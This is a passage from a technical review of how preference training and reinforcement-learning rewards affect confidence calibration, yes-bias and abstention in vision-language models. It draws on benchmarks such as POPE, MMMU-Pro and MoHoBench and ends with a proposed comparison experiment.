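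Half the questions call for a "yes", so these figures also give each model's accuracy on present and absent objects. The original model already said "yes" too rarely, and training made it do so even less often. The original said "yes" to about 79% of questions about objects in the picture, and RLAIF-V to about 66%. False "yes" answers fell only from about 2% to 1% on the random set, and from 9% to 3% on the hardest set.

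Adding the constant changes every question's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the questions rank by how strongly the model leaned towards "yes". If training had made the model worse at recognising objects, present and absent objects would have become more mixed in that ranking, and the shifted original should have been more accurate than RLAIF-V. Instead, the two had almost the same accuracy and gave the same answer to about 97% of questions. This suggests that training changed the model's threshold for answering "yes" rather than its ability to recognise objects.

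The same kind of shift closely matched Lee's other three preference-trained models. The match is less informative for CSR, which answered "yes" almost exactly as often as the original model, so there was little change to explain.

A shifted threshold also changes what a probability means. With a constant of −1, a model that would have given "yes" a probability of 60% gives it 36% on the same visual evidence. A developer could correct this shift with one number fitted on labelled images. But Lee did not measure calibration error, and POPE tests only whether objects are present. In captions, RLAIF-V did learn a preference for real objects that depended on the image, so a shifted threshold doesn't explain everything it learned.

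### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so users can only ask the model how sure it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the stated confidence of ten models, all since superseded, on images, videos, factual questions and mathematics. The table gives accuracy and calibration error for seven of them on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems.

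| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro calibration error (points) | MathVision accuracy | MathVision calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7 | 56.0% | 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4 | 52.4% | 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5 | 51.0% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1 | 43.0% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 49.6 | 24.9% | 66.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 49.2 | 28.3% | 61.2 |
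| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 45.2% | 43.3 | 30.5% | 59.8 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For GPT-4.1, this sum is about 97% on both tests, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sums are 88% and 91%. By this estimate, both models' stated confidence was close to certainty regardless of difficulty. Much of the variation in their calibration error therefore reflects differences in accuracy.

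On MathVision, OpenAI's o3 was only 5 points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was about a quarter as large. Xuan and colleagues point out that o3 and o4-mini can use images within their reasoning, which may help. OpenAI's models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

They also suggest that training for reasoning slightly improves calibration, citing the two Kimi models among others. But the sums for these two models differ by less than a point on each test, so the reasoning version's lower error seems to come from answering more questions correctly, not from stating its confidence more carefully.

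Most models were less well calibrated with pictures than with text. On IsoBench, which presents the same problem as text or as a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 20.0 points with text and 43.1 with pictures. GPT-4.1's was 13.1 with text and 21.6 with pictures. Only o3 was better calibrated with pictures overall, with an error of 8.1 points with text and 3.7 with pictures.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's stated confidence comes from examining the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes tests that replaced or removed parts of a model's reasoning, or made the reasoning express doubt. The stated confidence barely changed, and its connection to the image was the weakest of the connections tested. A model can get a low calibration error by learning roughly how often it is right on each type of question, but a user can't tell from that rate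 which particular answer to doubt.

### How rewards favour guessing

Imitation can teach a model to guess, and so can a reward that doesn't penalize errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. If each error loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Abstaining earns 0 either way. In general, with a penalty of k points per error, guessing scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3.

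GRPO trains the model to follow this incentive to guess. Suppose ten sampled answers contain three right guesses, six wrong ones and one abstention. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention gets an advantage of −0.65, the same as a wrong guess, so training makes both less likely. If wrong guesses lose 1 point instead, the abstention gets +0.33 and each wrong guess −0.78.

Another option is to let the model answer but reward it for stating an accurate confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sets out a reward of this kind, taken from earlier work by Damani and colleagues. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

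reward = s − (c − s)²

The squared term is the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) explains that this is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best average score when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, a stated confidence of 30% gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, while 90% gives 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. When the stated confidence matches the true chance p, the average reward is p², so greater accuracy also raises the reward.

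A logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. *EmoCaliber* (2025), a system that identifies emotions in images, adds log c to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. An error stated with 99% confidence lowers the reward by 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score.

### Training for calibrated confidence

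Confidence rewards can greatly reduce calibration error in vision-language models. *SAVOR* (2026) reports that GRPO alone raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Adding a confidence reward cut the calibration error from 27.2 to 8.5 points on the hardest POPE set and from 28.8 to 9.4 on HallusionBench. In an ablation on InternVL3-8B, removing the reward raised the error from 8.5 to 26.8 points but left accuracy largely unchanged, so the better calibration came from the reward and not from improved answers. Giving the reward too much weight slightly lowered the POPE score.

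Supervised fine-tuning may still be useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes text models that were first trained on examples of calibrated confidence. On a 2026 mathematics competition, with answers of up to 10,000 tokens, this preparation cut the final calibration error from 22.7 to 11.0 points. It also made the models less likely to repeat the same few confidence values.

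Training can also work on the answers themselves, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward for text models that favors agreement among the right answers in a GRPO group and differences among the wrong ones. Agreement between samples then becomes a better sign that an answer is right.

All three approaches improve calibration when it is measured against the final answer. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that such training can weaken the link between a model's stated confidence and its reasoning. Evaluations should therefore also test whether confidence falls when the relevant part of the image is removed.

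### Training models to abstain

Vision-language models often have internal evidence that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) presents 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The best of 16 models scored only 0.292 on a measure that requires answering when the outcome is clear and abstaining when it isn't. Yet simple probes of the models' internal states could distinguish the two cases, ranking them correctly up to 91% of the time. Training may therefore need to teach these models to use information they already have.

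Zhu, Duan and colleagues (*MoHoBench*, 2025) found that 28 models refused to answer an average of 21.3% of more than 12,000 unanswerable questions about images. They had kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary unanswerable questions. Adding noise to the images generally made models refuse less often, whereas a cautious model should refuse more often.

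Several studies have compared supervised fine-tuning with preference training on this problem. Suresh and colleagues used 900 MoHoBench questions. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss, while SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused without being told to.

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
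|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

The two methods with a supervised loss worked on every model, while DPO worked well on only one. This fits the evidence that a model may need to learn unfamiliar answers by imitation before preference training can reinforce them. But DPO can teach refusal under other conditions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with the older InternVL2.5-8B, refusals rose from 13.1% to 95.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 96.9% with DPO. DPO gave better reasons for refusing than supervised fine-tuning did (rated 4.9 out of 10, compared with 3.3), but its responses were less helpful overall (3.7, compared with 7.0).

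High refusal rates don't necessarily mean that a model has detected what is missing. Simply telling the three original models to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised their refusal rates by 19 to 45 points, depending on the model and whether the instruction came before or after the question. Moving an instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of questions, even though the images stayed the same.

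Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, studied questions about clear images that require knowledge of the world, such as where a landmark is. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question ten times and counted the question as known if at least 70% of the answers were right. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. The table shows the results when the model was not instructed to abstain, as shares of all 3,000 test questions.

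| Training | Right answers | Justified refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that preference methods are better balanced, but supervised fine-tuning has the highest total here. When the prompt included an instruction and two examples, ORPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, at 66.5% compared with 64.4%. Supervised fine-tuning made the model refuse many questions it could have answered, and DPO then removed most of the refusals, including justified ones. This may be because "I don't know" was the rejected answer in about 60% of the training pairs, so a model that learned only from the wording would learn to avoid it.

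*Drawing the Line* (2024) proposed using DPO to push the model towards the right answer when its own confidence is high and towards refusal when it is low. *HumblePRM* (2026) instead rewards each reasoning step. On 931 ambiguous cases, this raised the share in which the model declined and gave unclear visual evidence as the reason from 48.7% to 61.6%, while a reward for the final answer alone left it at 48.3%. The final-answer reward is the same whether the model misses the ambiguity or notices it and answers anyway. On images with clear evidence, the two rewards worked about equally well.

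Abstaining discards many true claims when confidence separates true and false claims poorly. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only claims that depend strongly enough on the image. It was tested on 1,440 claims about whether objects were present, half of them true. With errors limited to 5% of accepted claims, the filter accepted only 18% of all claims and rejected about two thirds of the true ones. With a limit of 20%, it accepted 40% of all claims.

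### The missing comparison on one model

In their studies, Suresh, Zhu, Song and their colleagues trained the same vision-language models with both supervised and preference methods, but they measured refusals, not calibration error. Xie and colleagues compared calibration error on matched data, but only for text. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods' calibration error on matched data for a vision-language model.

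Such an experiment should start from a model that hasn't yet had preference training, unlike Qwen3-4B. The model would answer several thousand questions about images, and people would check the answers. One copy would learn by supervised fine-tuning from the right answers, with "the image doesn't show enough" as the target where the evidence is missing. Another would learn by DPO from the same preferred answers paired with the model's own errors. Two more would learn by GRPO, one with a right-or-wrong reward and one with a reward that also penalized errors.

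The test questions would come in pairs, with the relevant object visible in one photograph and hidden in the other. For each question, researchers would record the probability the model assigned to its answer, its stated confidence and whether it abstained. They would repeat the training with several random seeds because refusal rates varied widely between seeds in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments.

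Researchers could then correct each model's probabilities with a constant for its "yes" threshold and a temperature, both fitted on separate images. If the differences between the models disappeared, preference training would have changed only the scale of their confidence, which is easy to correct. If models trained with DPO or GRPO still gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones more often than supervised fine-tuned models did, the problem would be more serious, because neither correction can restore a model's ability to distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong.
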